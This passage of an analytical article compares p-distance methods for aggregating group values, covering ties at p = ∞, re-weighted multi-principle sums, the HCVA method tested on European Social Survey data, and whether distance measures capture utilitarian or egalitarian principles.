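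Combining p = 2 with p = ∞ works without re-weighting, because the distance for p = 2 has no sharp corner. Compared with p = 2 alone, the combination lowers the largest residual from 4.57 to 4.00 and raises the mean by only 0.01.

The mix of p = 1 and p = 2 is an ordinary compromise. Its mean is slightly worse than for p = 1, its variance is worse than for p = 2, and its largest residual is between the two. The utilitarian principle has more influence on the result, as in the six-member example, but doesn't determine it alone.

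All the means are lowered by entries that compare a criterion with itself, since nobody could disagree about those. For p = 1, the total of 184.17 and the mean of 1.05 imply 175 residuals, which is 25 entries for each of seven people. Five of each person's entries compare a criterion with itself, and without them the mean would be about 1.32.

### Ties at p = ∞

The most striking contrast in the table is between p = ∞ alone, with a mean residual of 3.03, and the combinations that include it, with means from 1.13 to 1.21. Salas-Molina and colleagues attribute the lower means to the principles added to p = ∞. However, all these combinations have the same largest residual as p = ∞ alone, to the two decimals published, so they are equally good by the egalitarian standard.

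The tie arises the same way as in the European data. Here each consensus grade can take any value within 4 points of all seven answers, and the software returned a consensus with a high mean. The consensus for p = 2 and p = ∞ also meets this condition, with a mean of 1.21.

The re-weighted consensus for p = 1 and p = ∞ reaches the egalitarian minimum of 4. It must also have the smallest total gap of any consensus that does, since otherwise a better one would exist. An egalitarian who broke ties in favour of the smallest total would therefore get the same result. Breaking the tie accounts for the entire fall in the mean from 3.03 to 1.13, and the largest gap stays at 4. The comparison with p = 1 shows a trade-off between the principles, because the group accepts a 7% higher mean to remove the gaps above 4.

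The p = ∞ row suggests how arbitrary the software's choice was. If the recreationists' 35 comparisons of a criterion with itself all had residuals of zero, a mean of 3.03 would require a variance of at least 2.29, but the published variance is 1.75. If this row counts the same 175 residuals as the others, the consensus for p = ∞ must have differed from all seven people's judgments on whether a criterion is as important as itself. The formula allowed this because those residuals were no larger than 4.

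Nordström and colleagues had already found such a tie in 2009, with the same seven recreationists. They used the other definition of the worst-off member, the person with the largest total disagreement. Minimising only the worst-off member's disagreement reduced it to 23.60 and gave a group total of 157.74. When they also gave the group's total a small weight, they got a second consensus with the same 23.60 but a group total of 132.55. They discarded the first consensus because the second lowered the group's total without increasing the worst-off member's disagreement.

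Their study also shows how little room there can be for compromise. The purely utilitarian consensus had a total of 130.15 and left the worst-off person at 26.00. A third consensus fell in between, at 130.55 and 25.60. They list it as the best answer for utilitarian weights above 0.45 and up to 0.50, but by their figures it is best only at 0.50, where all three have the same weighted sum.

Ties at p = ∞ can be broken in more than one reasonable way, and the choice affects who is protected. Adding p = 1 selects the smallest total, so each consensus grade stays at the median unless that would leave someone more than 4 points away. Adding p = 2 pulls every grade towards the mean, which lowers the variance from 1.92 to 1.45 but raises the mean from 1.13 to 1.21. A third option is to apply the egalitarian rule to each comparison separately, placing each consensus grade midway between the two extreme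 answers. If the answers to one comparison span 6 points, the midpoint leaves nobody more than 3 points away, whereas the combined methods still allow a gap of 4.

A very large finite p gives the same midpoints, because each comparison then has its own solution. Salas-Molina and colleagues conclude that in this data set no p from 3 upwards differs significantly from p = ∞. That conclusion depends on which of the tied consensuses represents p = ∞, and they caution that their results may not hold for other data.

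### From residuals to forest plans

Salas-Molina and colleagues report the residuals but not the consensus grades, so readers can't tell from their test whether combining principles would have changed the plan for the forest. The original study gives some indication. Nordström and colleagues converted the recreationists' consensus into weights for the five criteria. Moving from the utilitarian setting to the more egalitarian one lowered the first criterion's weight from 0.60 to 0.58 and the third's from 0.12 to 0.02, and raised the fifth's from 0.04 to 0.12. They used the utilitarian weights, arguing that the majority's view was appropriate among members of the same social group.

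The choice of principle mattered more when combining the rankings of the four groups. The timber producers ranked the 12 candidate plans very differently from the other three groups, which largely agreed with one another. Under the utilitarian setting, the consensus was identical to the timber producers' ranking whenever they had more weight than the other groups combined. The egalitarian setting often placed plans favoured by each camp near the top when the weights were fairly even. Nordström and colleagues considered these rankings the most promising for a polarised dispute, because people are unlikely to trust a process that simply returns their opponents' preferences.

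These egalitarian rankings may also have a tie problem. To produce them, the researchers again minimised only the largest gap, this time without adding a small weight for the total, so other rankings with different plans at the top may have fitted equally well.

### What an equal contribution means

Salas-Molina and colleagues say that the re-weighted principles contribute equally. They measure balance by Ψ, the variance of the terms in the sum, which is zero when all terms are equal. In the forest test, Ψ for p = 1 and p = ∞ falls from 7,936.10 with the plain sum to 0.00 with the re-weighted one.

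Most of that fall comes from the change of scale, not from a fairer consensus. The purely utilitarian consensus has a total gap of 184.17 and a largest gap of 6. The variance of these two numbers is 7,936.10. Dividing each by its best value turns them into 1.0 and 1.5, whose variance is 0.06, but changes neither the consensus nor the position of the worst-off recreationist. For p = 1 and p = 2, the purely utilitarian consensus would score 0.00 after division, to two decimals. A low Ψ therefore can't show that both principles have shaped the result.

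Equal terms also don't imply equal influence. In the six-member example, the re-weighted sum of p = 2 and p = ∞ gives the same answer as p = ∞ alone. A principle's influence depends on how much its term worsens as the consensus moves away from that principle's best answer, and dividing by the best value doesn't equalise this change.

The division sets a rate of exchange, in which a 1% rise in the total gap above its minimum counts the same as a 1% rise in the largest gap above its minimum. In Lycksele, this makes one point off the largest gap worth about 46 points off the total gap (184.17 / 4). For the six members, the rate is 2.5 to 1. If a group grows while its members' opinions keep the same proportions, the rate rises with its size. A utilitarian who counts every unit of loss equally has no reason to accept that a unit borne by the worst-off member should count for more in a bigger group.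 An egalitarian who gives absolute priority to the worst-off would reject any fixed rate.

Other rescalings give other rates. To compare the forest plans, Nordström and colleagues rescaled each criterion so that the best plan scored 0 and the worst scored 1. The group could rescale the two principles in the same way. Moving from the utilitarian consensus to the best of the tied egalitarian ones lowers the largest gap by 2 points and raises the total gap by about 14, so one point off the largest gap would be worth about 7 points of total gap instead of 46. The group might then stop before reducing the largest gap to 4. Philosophers face a similar choice of scale when they weigh whole moral theories against one another.

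The re-weighted method also does not reflect how many members support each principle. The recreationists stated which criteria mattered to them, but nobody asked whether they were utilitarians or egalitarians. Even if all seven had been egalitarians, the re-weighted sum of p = 1 and p = ∞ would have produced the same consensus. Trevorrow and Ajmeri, who later used the method as a baseline on survey data, include members' preferences between principles in their own calculation.

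## Deriving one principle from the members, and how the approaches compare

Trevorrow and Ajmeri ask the members how the group should settle its differences, and their method, Hierarchical Consensus Value Aggregation (HCVA), uses the answers to set p. Neither the methods with one fixed p nor the re-weighted sum includes this step. Trevorrow and Ajmeri also used survey data to compare HCVA with four other methods, including the multi-principle method of Salas-Molina, Bistaffa and Rodríguez-Aguilar (2023).

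This workshop paper is the main evidence on how the approaches compare. The University of Bristol research profile *Joseph A Trevorrow* lists it as accepted for the proceedings of VALE, a workshop on value engineering in AI held in October 2025. According to VALE 2025's *Call for papers*, the review was single-blind, so the reviewers knew who had written each paper.

### From stated principles to one value of p

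HCVA has four steps:

1. Each member states a preference between utilitarianism and egalitarianism, on the same 0-to-1 scale as for values. Alice, for instance, prefers egalitarianism at 0.9.
2. The computer merges these preferences into one by minimising the p-distance. It does this at p = 1.0, then at 1.1, 1.2 and so on, until another step changes the result by less than 0.005.
3. It averages all the merged preferences and picks the p whose merged preference is closest to that average.
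4. It uses this p to merge the members' value systems.

Trevorrow and Ajmeri repeat the merge at many values of p because any single value would favour one of the principles. Merging at p = 1 would settle a disagreement about utilitarianism in the utilitarian way, and at a very high p in the egalitarian way. They acknowledge that averaging only dilutes this bias. The average also depends on the stopping threshold, since a looser one would end the search sooner and favour lower values of p. As future work, they suggest replacing the average with other researchers' voting method for reaching a consensus from pairwise comparisons.

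Members state their principles for a particular context, so p can differ between Bob's hospital and metro decisions. Within one decision, HCVA uses the same p for the judgements of actions and for the preferences between values, whereas Lera-Leri and colleagues kept the two separate.

Trevorrow and Ajmeri describe HCVA as a form of reflective equilibrium, which in moral philosophy means adjusting both general principles and judgements of particular cases until they agree. HCVA covers only half of that process, because the principle determines how the computer merges the members' values, but members cannot revise their principle after seeing the result as part of the method.

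### A group that agrees about the principle

Suppose every member prefers egalitarianism at 0.9. The merged preference is then 0.9 at every p, because 0.9 matches every member's preference exactly. The search ends after its first comparison, between p = 1.0 and p = 1.1. Both give a merged preference equal to the average, 0.9. The written procedure has no rule for such a tie, but p is at most 1.1 either way. HCVA would therefore merge the values of unanimous egalitarians in an almost purely utilitarian way.

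The same problem arises when a group's members disagree. Suppose six members grade egalitarianism against utilitarianism at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, so five lean utilitarian. In a second group, each member holds the opposite view, with grades of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1, so five lean egalitarian. The table shows the merged preference for egalitarianism if the search runs from p = 1.0 to p = 3.0.

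| p | Mostly utilitarian group | Mostly egalitarian group |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.300 | 0.700 |
| 1.5 | 0.316 | 0.684 |
| 2.0 | 0.367 | 0.633 |
| 2.5 | 0.410 | 0.590 |
| 3.0 | 0.439 | 0.561 |
| Average of all 21 results | 0.365 | 0.635 |

In both groups the result closest to the average is the one for p = 2.0, so two groups with opposite views of fairness end up with the same principle. Every number in the right-hand column is 1 minus its neighbour, as is the average, so the distances from the average are identical. The same is true of any group and its mirror image. Adding 0.1 to every member's preference for egalitarianism would not change p either. As written, the procedure depends on how the members' preferences are spread, not on which principle they favour.

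The result also depends heavily on the stopping rule. For these six members, the merged preference is 0.300 at both p = 1.0 and p = 1.1, so the rule in step 2, read literally, would end the search there and choose one of those values. In the paper's summary of the procedure, the threshold applies to the minimised distance instead, which would let the search continue. If it ran to p = 10, the chosen p would be about 3.5.

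One detail of Trevorrow and Ajmeri's experiment suggests that the code they released contains a step missing from their written description. They gave the multi-principle method a list of p values found from the members' stated principles. The written procedure can't produce such a list, because a group of one is always unanimous, so each member would get a p of 1.0 or 1.1. They must therefore have converted preferences to p values in some other way, at least for that method. They don't describe this conversion or say whether HCVA used it too.

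Therefore, the procedure as written certainly doesn't select an egalitarian p for an egalitarian group. The published results may have the same fault, depending on the code.

A more direct conversion could use the merged preference to set how far the consensus lies between the utilitarian and egalitarian extremes. A merged preference of 0.5 would give the transition point, and unanimous, absolute support for egalitarianism would give p = ∞. Trevorrow and Ajmeri don't propose this, and it would still leave open which p to use for merging the members' principles.

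### The survey data

The test used the 2016 round of the European Social Survey, which interviews at least 1,500 people in most participating countries. The members were countries, weighted equally, and the published votes imply that there were 23.

Trevorrow and Ajmeri chose two values, tradition and hedonism, based on how important respondents considered it to follow customs and to have a good time. The policy was a social benefit scheme for the whole European Union, and the survey asked respondents whether they were for or against it. The method needs a separate judgement of the scheme under each value, but the paper doesn't explain how the two judgements were obtained.

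Trevorrow and Ajmeri inferred the members' ethical principles from one survey question, which asked whether respondents agreed that differences in living standards should be small in a fair society. They counted agreement as egalitarian and disagreement as utilitarian, and left out respondents who were indifferent. In the five countries for which they published numbers, the egalitarian share was 88% in Austria, 81% in Belgium and Switzerland, 79% in Germany and 57% in Czechia.

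This question is a weak measure of support for the two principles. Someone who disagrees with the statement may believe that people deserve what they earn, which is not a utilitarian view. A utilitarian may agree with it, because an extra euro usually does more good in a poor household than in a rich one. The statement is also about living standards in society generally, whereas HCVA needs views on how a group should merge conflicting values, and is meant to use principles stated for a particular decision. Trevorrow and Ajmeri acknowledge that the question was not designed for this purpose. They assume that respondents answered without regard to their own position, which rules out strategic answers.

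The comparison covered five methods:

- utilitarian aggregation, with p = 1;
- egalitarian aggregation, with p = 10 standing in for infinity;
- the transition point, which was 2.2 in these data;
- the multi-principle method, which minimises several p-distances together and here received the list of members' p values;
- HCVA, which selected p = 2.5.

The table shows the five consensuses. The verdict weights the two judgements by the preferences, as in Alice's case, and can range from −1 to 1.

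| Method | Preference for tradition | Scheme under tradition | Scheme under hedonism | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.35 | 0.00 | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Transition point | 0.35 | −0.03 | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| HCVA | 0.36 | −0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Multi-principle | 0.37 | −0.05 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| Egalitarian | 0.37 | −0.05 | 0.01 | −0.01 |

The choice of method hardly matters for this decision, because all five consensuses rank hedonism well above tradition and are practically neutral on the scheme. The paper's verdict of −0.02 for the transition point also appears to be wrong, since the published figures give about −0.004 and rounding can't account for the difference. With the recalculated value, HCVA and the transition point give almost the same verdict as well as almost the same consensus.

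### Votes and residuals

To compare the methods, Trevorrow and Ajmeri had each country "vote" for the consensus closest to its own value system. They counted the votes first by first choices only, and then by a Borda count, in which a country gives 4 points to the closest consensus, 3 to the next and so on, down to 0 for the furthest. They also measured each country's residual, its distance from each consensus, on a normalised scale.

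| Method | Borda score | First choices | Median residual | Variance of residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCVA | 76 | 10 | 0.114 | 0.006 |
| Transition point | 70 | 7 | 0.062 | 0.008 |
| Multi-principle | 39 | 1 | 0.076 | 0.006 |
| Utilitarian | 27 | 4 | 0.318 | 0.016 |
| Egalitarian | 18 | 1 | 0.651 | 0.016 |

HCVA came first in both votes, with the transition point close behind. On residuals, however, the transition point did best, with the lowest median, and the multi-principle method (0.076) also did better than HCVA (0.114).

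Trevorrow and Ajmeri conclude that HCVA is the most representative method and fairer than the baselines. The second claim is doubtful by their own measure of fairness, the spread of residuals. HCVA's residuals have the same variance as the multi-principle method's to three decimals, and Trevorrow and Ajmeri note that the multi-principle residuals have a narrower interquartile range, the span containing the middle half of the countries.

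They repeated the test with individual respondents as the members. The published votes add up to 39,939 people. HCVA was the first choice of 23,004 of them, and the transition point was the first choice of 11,119. The multi-principle consensus was nobody's first choice, but it came third in the Borda count, well ahead of the utilitarian and egalitarian consensuses.

### What the votes measure

The votes take no account of the members' ethical principles, which HCVA was designed to add. An egalitarian country votes for the consensus closest to its values, even if that consensus is the utilitarian one. Charlie's approval of how the city placed its metro stations would not count in such a vote.

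Trevorrow and Ajmeri say that HCVA would do best on every metric if the metrics included principles, but they publish no figures for this. Such a result could be partly because HCVA would be scored against the same answers used to set its p.

Voting also doesn't show how small the differences are. Their paper gives full value systems for five countries, and the table shows how far each is from the five consensuses. The distance is the sum of the gaps on four numbers (the two preferences and the two judgements). The multi-principle and egalitarian consensuses share a column because their published figures are identical.

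| Country | Utilitarian | Transition point | HCVA | Multi-principle and egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Belgium | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Switzerland | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Czechia | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Germany | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Switzerland is far from every consensus and Belgium is close to all of them. The distances within each row differ only slightly. Austria and Czechia are 0.01 closer to their first choice than to their second, and in the other three countries the leading methods are tied to two decimals. A country's vote counts the same whether its margin is narrow or wide.

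The multi-principle and egalitarian methods produce consensuses that are the same to two decimals, but their Borda scores are 39 and 18. That 21-point gap would result if 22 of the 23 countries ranked the multi-principle consensus immediately above the egalitarian one and the remaining country did the reverse. Differences in the third decimal place would be enough to produce those rankings.

A method's score also depends on which rivals are in the test. HCVA and the transition point have nearly the same p and consensus, so a country that is close to one is usually close to the other, and both tend to earn Borda points for beating the same three rivals. Together they have 146 of the 230 points. But their similarity reduces the first-choice votes each receives, because they divide their supporters. Without the transition point, many of its seven first choices would probably have gone to HCVA.

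A similar cause may explain why the multi-principle method was not the first choice of any of the 39,939 respondents. A consensus that lies between two close rivals can be everybody's second or third choice, because each person is always slightly closer to one of the rivals. The method's third place in the Borda count fits this explanation.

### Identical answers with different residuals

The residuals measure distance directly, so they could have avoided these problems. However, the published figures can't all be correct if they are on the same scale. The median residual is 0.651 for the egalitarian consensus and 0.076 for the multi-principle consensus, although the two consensuses are identical to two decimals.

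Rounding can't explain the difference. Two numbers that both round to 0.37 are at most 0.01 apart, so the two consensuses, with four numbers each, are at most 0.04 apart in total. Each country's distances from the two consensuses can therefore differ by at most 0.04. The same limit applies to the medians of those distances, but the published medians differ by 0.575.

Normalising all the residuals by the same factor wouldn't produce such a gap either, because distances among the five countries in the table already range from 0.09 to 0.82. Even if normalisation stretched the distances to run from 0 to 1, a gap of 0.04 would still be smaller than 0.1.

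The utilitarian residuals raise the same difficulty. The utilitarian consensus is very close to the transition-point consensus, but its median residual is 0.318, about five times that of the transition point. In the table of five countries, the medians are similar, ranging from 0.21 for the transition point to 0.27 for the multi-principle and egalitarian methods.

Trevorrow and Ajmeri may have normalised each method's residuals separately, in which case the medians can't be compared across methods. There may also be a mistake in the figure or in the table of consensuses. Until this is resolved, the residuals don't show that the multi-principle method leaves members better off than HCVA does, or that egalitarian aggregation leaves them much worse off.

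The matching consensuses also limit what the test can show about combining principles. Salas-Molina and colleagues designed their method to balance several principles, but in this test it produced nearly the same consensus as egalitarianism alone. The cause is unclear, because the paper doesn't report the p values, the weights, or whether the terms were re-weighted. Since most of the published countries lean egalitarian, the p values may have been mostly high. If so, HCVA's lead of 76 to 39 is mostly a comparison between a consensus for p = 2.5 and one for a much higher p. A multi-principle consensus between the extremes might have scored differently.

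### Eight invented sets of principles

Trevorrow and Ajmeri also replaced the countries' principles with eight invented sets and kept their value systems unchanged. In two sets, every country leaned towards the same principle. In the other six, the principles depended on the countries' values, and a country could support or oppose a principle because the resulting consensus suited its values. The percentages in the table are the share of possible consensuses they used to build a set, leaving out those close to indifference. Each cell gives the Borda score, with first choices in brackets.

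| Invented principles | Transition point | HCVA | Multi-principle | Utilitarian | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly aligned with values (upper quartile) | 70 (7) | 76 (10) | 39 (1) | 27 (4) | 18 (1) |
| Weakly aligned with values (lower quartile) | 82 (15) | 57 (2) | 45 (1) | 25 (3) | 21 (2) |
| All egalitarian | 75 (11) | 63 (6) | 47 (1) | 27 (4) | 18 (1) |
| All utilitarian | 79 (15) | 52 (4) | 50 (1) | 24 (1) | 25 (2) |
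| Supporting values, 75% | 76 (12) | 57 (6) | 49 (1) | 30 (3) | 18 (1) |
| Supporting values, 50% | 79 (15) | 52 (4) | 51 (1) | 23 (1) | 25 (2) |
| Opposing values, 75% | 79 (15) | 49 (3) | 53 (1) | 31 (3) | 18 (1) |
| Opposing values, 50% | 79 (15) | 49 (3) | 53 (1) | 31 (3) | 18 (1) |

The transition point, which does not use the members' principles, ranks first in seven of the eight sets. HCVA ranks first only when principles and values are strongly aligned. It ranks second in five sets. In the two sets where principles oppose values, it ranks third, behind the transition point and the multi-principle method.

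HCVA's one win adds little to the survey result. All ten scores in that row are the same as in the test with real principles, and so are the results for individual respondents. HCVA most likely selected the same p both times, which would make the two wins a single result. The two "opposing" rows are also identical to each other, so the eight sets provide fewer than eight separate tests.

The table also confirms that a consensus's scores depend on the other consensuses it is compared with. The transition-point consensus and the countries' value systems are the same in every row, but that consensus's Borda score varies between 70 and 82 and its number of first choices between 7 and 15. These changes come entirely from the HCVA and multi-principle consensuses, which change with the invented principles.

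HCVA does slightly better in the results for individual respondents. With all 39,939 respondents, the transition point again has the higher Borda score in seven sets, but HCVA has more first choices in the all-egalitarian set, 21,376 against 13,343. Among the Austrian respondents alone, HCVA has both the higher Borda score and more first choices in that set.

Trevorrow and Ajmeri's explanation for the pattern is that HCVA does well when members' principles reflect their values, and the transition point does better when they don't. The two "supporting" sets fit this explanation poorly. HCVA scores 57 and 52 in them, only slightly more than the 49 it scores when principles oppose values, and the transition point scores far higher in all four sets.

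HCVA's design makes the explanation even harder to accept. Its first stage uses only the list of stated principles, not which member holds which. Reassigning the principles at random among the countries would therefore leave p and the final consensus unchanged. The votes depend only on values, so HCVA's scores wouldn't change either. A match between a member's principle and that member's own values therefore can't help HCVA directly. The invented principles affect its scores only by changing the p it selects, and the paper doesn't report p for these sets.

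This also shows a limit of HCVA, which treats members as individuals with both values and principles but keeps no connection between the two. Without that connection, HCVA can't distinguish an egalitarian minority that wants protection for its own values from one that wants protection for the values of whoever is worst off.

### Testing delegation

Trevorrow and Ajmeri say HCVA differs from earlier work mainly in delegating the principle, which means letting the members choose it. They write that earlier multi-principle methods "do not test for effectiveness of delegation of principles to agents". This accurately describes the earlier experiments, including the forest study.

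The multi-principle method allows delegation. Salas-Molina and colleagues leave the list of principles open, and members can supply it as easily as a designer can. In the survey test, the members supplied it through the p values found from their stated principles. Trevorrow and Ajmeri acknowledge when they discuss the scores that the members' principles define both HCVA and the multi-principle baseline. Their experiment therefore tested two forms of delegation, one that reduces the members' principles to a single p and one that keeps several in the calculation. The other three methods, including the transition point, served as comparisons without delegation.

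For a group that only wants a consensus close to most members' values, neither form of asking about principles brought a reliable advantage. With the real survey answers, HCVA beat the transition point by 6 Borda points out of 230, and the multi-principle method finished 31 points behind it. With the invented principles, the transition point beat both methods in seven of eight sets.

However, members who care about principles may want something else. An egalitarian asks the group to move towards its most distant member, even if that leaves most countries further from the consensus. HCVA would lose votes in this test if it followed such a request faithfully, so a low score could mean either that the method misread the members' principles or that it respected them.

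A better test of delegation would run the same aggregation method twice on the same value systems, once with a p derived from the members' principles and once with a p chosen by the designer. The members would then see both results and say which they would accept as the group's decision. The European Social Survey can't show which result its respondents would accept, because they never saw a consensus.

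## Whether a distance measure can stand for an ethical principle

Every method described so far represents an ethical principle by one or more values of p. Lera-Leri and colleagues note that González-Pachón and Romero studied the ethical meaning of p only for p = 1 and p = ∞. Whoever sets p, the result can accurately be called "utilitarian" or "egalitarian" only if minimising a distance amounts to following that theory.

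### Opinions and welfare

Utilitarianism is about how well people's lives go. Rawls's difference principle, which permits inequalities only when they benefit the worst-off, is about primary goods, such as income and opportunities, which people need whatever their plans. The p-distance instead measures how far the consensus departs from what each member said.

In the example of the six members who compared tradition with security, the consensus for p = 1 is 0.3. The two members who answered 0.3 agree with it exactly, yet one of them could be the poorest in the group, and the member at 0.9 could be the richest. Raising p would then move the consensus towards the richest member, even though the change is justified as helping the worst-off.

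Economists usually define the two rules in terms of utility. Gonzalez and Pnevmatikos (2023), in *A Story of Consistency*, give each member a number for how good each option is for that member. The Bentham rule selects the option with the highest total, and the Rawls rule selects the option whose lowest number is highest. Both rules satisfy four axioms:

- Nonemptiness: the rule always selects at least one option.
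- Anonymity: swapping two members' utilities does not change the result.
- Unanimity: if some options are best for everybody, the rule selects only from those.
- Continuity: an option that wins for utilities arbitrarily close to the actual ones also wins for the actual ones.

A fifth axiom, about uncertainty, distinguishes between the rules. In the paper's example, two colleagues, Jeremy and John, must choose between working in a laboratory and a café, and their utilities depend on the weather. The numbers below are invented to show the difference.

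| | Laboratory (Jeremy, John) | Café (Jeremy, John) | Bentham rule | Rawls rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 1, 1 | 0, 4 | Café | Laboratory |
| Rain | 1, 1 | 4, 0 | Café | Laboratory |
| Average, with equal chances | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | Café | Café |
| Worst case for each | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | Laboratory | Laboratory |

The Rawls rule selects the laboratory in either weather but switches to the café when the colleagues know only the odds. Gonzalez and Pnevmatikos prove that the Bentham rule is the only rule that satisfies the four axioms and never switches in this way. The Bentham rule does switch from the café to the laboratory when each colleague assumes the worst, and only the Rawls rule satisfies the four axioms and avoids that kind of switch.

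These definitions also provide the best defence of the p-distance. If a member's utility is the negative of the gap, then for a single comparison the Bentham rule selects the p = 1 consensus and the Rawls rule selects the p = ∞ consensus. When a group is drafting a joint statement of its values, closeness to a member's view is a reasonable measure of that member's satisfaction, and a survey may not provide a better one.

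The defence assumes that a gap of 0.2 lowers every member's welfare by the same amount and that a gap of 0.4 lowers it by twice as much. If the loss grows with the square of the gap instead, the consensus with the greatest total welfare is the mean, and a utilitarian should choose p = 2. The egalitarian label still applies, because the member with the largest gap also has the largest squared gap. Earlier work by d'Aspremont and others, which Gonzalez and Pnevmatikos summarise, found the same asymmetry. Utilitarians must compare the size of gains and losses across people, whereas a rule closely related to the Rawls rule only requires comparing who is worse off. Both labels fail when the same gap matters far more to some members than to others.

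### Values of p between 1 and infinity

Salas-Molina and colleagues regard only p = 1, 2 and ∞ as easy to interpret. They found little difference between p = 3 and p = ∞ for the forest recreationists, though ties at p = ∞ make the comparison less clear.

The boundary is different in other data. Lera-Leri and colleagues calculated higher limit points, especially for the Dutch energy consultation. Their test differed from the one used for the forest data, but their results still suggest that p = 5 could be "egalitarian" for the recreationists and well short of egalitarian for the Dutch participants.

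*Finding Our Moral Values* (Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso, 2025), a shorter version of the paper by Abia and colleagues, is more optimistic. It calls the choice of p "a policy lever for calibrated pluralism", and its comparison of the settings lists no risk of bias for intermediate values, although it adds that the right p is hard to find. But the same p means different things for different groups, so a designer can't calibrate much by choosing it.

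The theorems about Jeremy and John lead to a more precise objection. Suppose utilities are the negatives of the gaps, and a rule selects the option with the smallest sum of gaps raised to the power p. For any p strictly between 1 and ∞, this rule satisfies the four shared axioms but is neither the Bentham rule nor the Rawls rule, so it must violate both consistency axioms. A group that chooses p = 3 as a compromise loses both the utilitarian's consistency under known odds and the egalitarian's consistency in the worst case.

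Even so, an intermediate p has a precise meaning as a rate of exchange. A very small reduction in a gap lowers the sum in proportion to the gap raised to the power p − 1. Compared with trimming a gap of 0.1, trimming a gap of 0.6 by the same amount is worth:

- the same at p = 1;
- 6 times as much at p = 2;
- 36 times as much at p = 3.

Salas-Molina and colleagues mention a parallel in economics, Atkinson's 1970 inequality measure, which includes a number for how strongly a society dislikes inequality. They describe p as a degree of "utilitarian aversion". The members could discuss which rate they find acceptable without naming any theory.

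However, people can accept the same rate for different moral reasons, so p doesn't identify the principle behind their choice. A utilitarian who thinks harm grows with the square of the gap will choose p = 2. So will someone who thinks harm grows in proportion to the gap but gives priority to those who lose most.

Mixing p = 1 with p = ∞ avoids intermediate values of p, and Salas-Molina and colleagues consider the mixing weights easier to interpret than p. Such mixtures also have some support in welfare economics, where Bossert and Kamaga have looked for axioms that justify them. But the weights mean little until someone chooses a common scale for the two distances.

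### What a member's weight does

A member's weight disappears at p = ∞ in the formula of Lera-Leri and colleagues but not in that of Salas-Molina and colleagues. If gᵢ is the member's gap on a single comparison and wᵢ is the weight, which both papers describe as social influence, the two distances are:

Lera-Leri: [ Σ wᵢ · gᵢᵖ ]^(1/p) = [ Σ ( wᵢ^(1/p) · gᵢ )ᵖ ]^(1/p)

Salas-Molina: [ Σ wᵢᵖ · gᵢᵖ ]^(1/p) = [ Σ ( wᵢ · gᵢ )ᵖ ]^(1/p)

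As p grows, each distance approaches the largest of the terms in round brackets. In the first formula, the weight in each term is wᵢ^(1/p), which approaches 1 for any positive weight, so the limit is the largest unweighted gap. For example, a weight of 2 multiplies the gap by 2 at p = 1, by 1.41 at p = 2 and by 1.07 at p = 10. In the second formula, the weight stays wᵢ at every p, so the limit is the largest weighted gap.

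The table shows the consensus for the six members when the one at 0.9 has a weight of 2.

| p | Equal weights | Weight of 2, Lera-Leri | Weight of 2, Salas-Molina |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| ∞ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

At p = 3, the two formulas differ by 0.12, twice the difference between p = 2 and p = ∞ under the first formula. Where the weight goes in the formula can therefore matter more than the choice of principle.

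Each formula is defensible for a particular kind of weight. In the first, giving a member a weight of 2 has the same effect as adding a second member with identical grades, which is right when the weights count people. Rawls's rule depends on how badly off the worst-off are, not on how many of them there are, so headcounts should have no effect at p = ∞.

In the second formula, a weight of 2 doubles the gap itself. This suits weights that express how much is at stake, such as a higher weight for a resident who can't climb stairs. It also partly answers the welfare objection, because equal gaps no longer have to count as equal losses.

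A group's social influence doesn't measure its size or how much its members have at stake. Suppose drivers have 80% of the influence in a city and cyclists have 20%, and their positions on a scale from car park to bike lane are 0 and 1. At p = ∞, the first formula gives 0.5. The second gives 0.2, because the cyclists' distance from the result must be four times the drivers' to count equally. The second formula therefore gives extra protection to the more influential group, which is hard to describe as Rawlsian.

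The order in which a formula combines the gaps also matters ethically. Lera-Leri and colleagues pool every gap of every member, so p determines both how a member's own gaps add up and how members are weighed against one another. At p = 1 a member's loss is the sum of their gaps, and at p = ∞ it is their largest gap. Raising p to protect the worst-off member therefore also changes what counts as being badly off. Abia and colleagues avoid this in their general formula by calculating one distance for each member before applying p.

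### Rights, duties and protected values

A person's right not to be tortured doesn't depend on how far anyone's opinion lies from a consensus. Changing p alters how much large gaps count, regardless of what those gaps are about. For every finite p, the merged judgement of an action lies between the lowest and highest judgements that members gave. If all members approve of breaking a promise to an outsider, the group approves too, whatever principle the designer has chosen.

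The scale has no room for protected values either. These are values that their holders refuse to trade for any amount of something else. Suppose one member treats religious freedom in this way and grades it at 1 against economic growth, while a second member grades it at 0.4. For every p above 1, the consensus is 0.7. Both agree that a certain policy demotes religious freedom (−0.4) and strongly promotes growth (+1). The first member's own verdict is −0.4, but the group's is:

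0.7 × (−0.4) + 0.3 × 1 = +0.02

The group adopts the policy. The first member used a grade of 1 to mean "never", but the formula treats it as a strong preference that other members' grades can outweigh.

The best reply relies on the conditions that Salas-Molina and colleagues let a designer place on the consensus, and has little to do with p. Some of these conditions could be moral. For instance, the designer could require that the merged judgement of torture be negative or that religious freedom keep a grade of at least 0.9. Simple limits of this kind keep the problem convex.

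Setting conditions on the consensus would protect some rights, but somebody has to choose those conditions before the aggregation begins, and the conditions may conflict. If one member insists on a grade of at least 0.9 for tradition over hedonism and another insists on at least 0.9 for hedonism over tradition, no consensus satisfies both. Limiting a preference grade also doesn't guarantee the decision, because the decision is calculated by multiplying the merged preferences by the merged judgements. To rule out a particular policy, the designer would have to merge the preferences first and then restrict the judgements.

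A method could also let members reject the agreement, which the method of Lera-Leri and colleagues doesn't do. The separate agreements of Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues allow for a refusal to trade, but they don't help a group that must make a single decision. Philosophers who weigh whole moral theories against one another can include theories of duties and rights directly.

### One value with opposite readings

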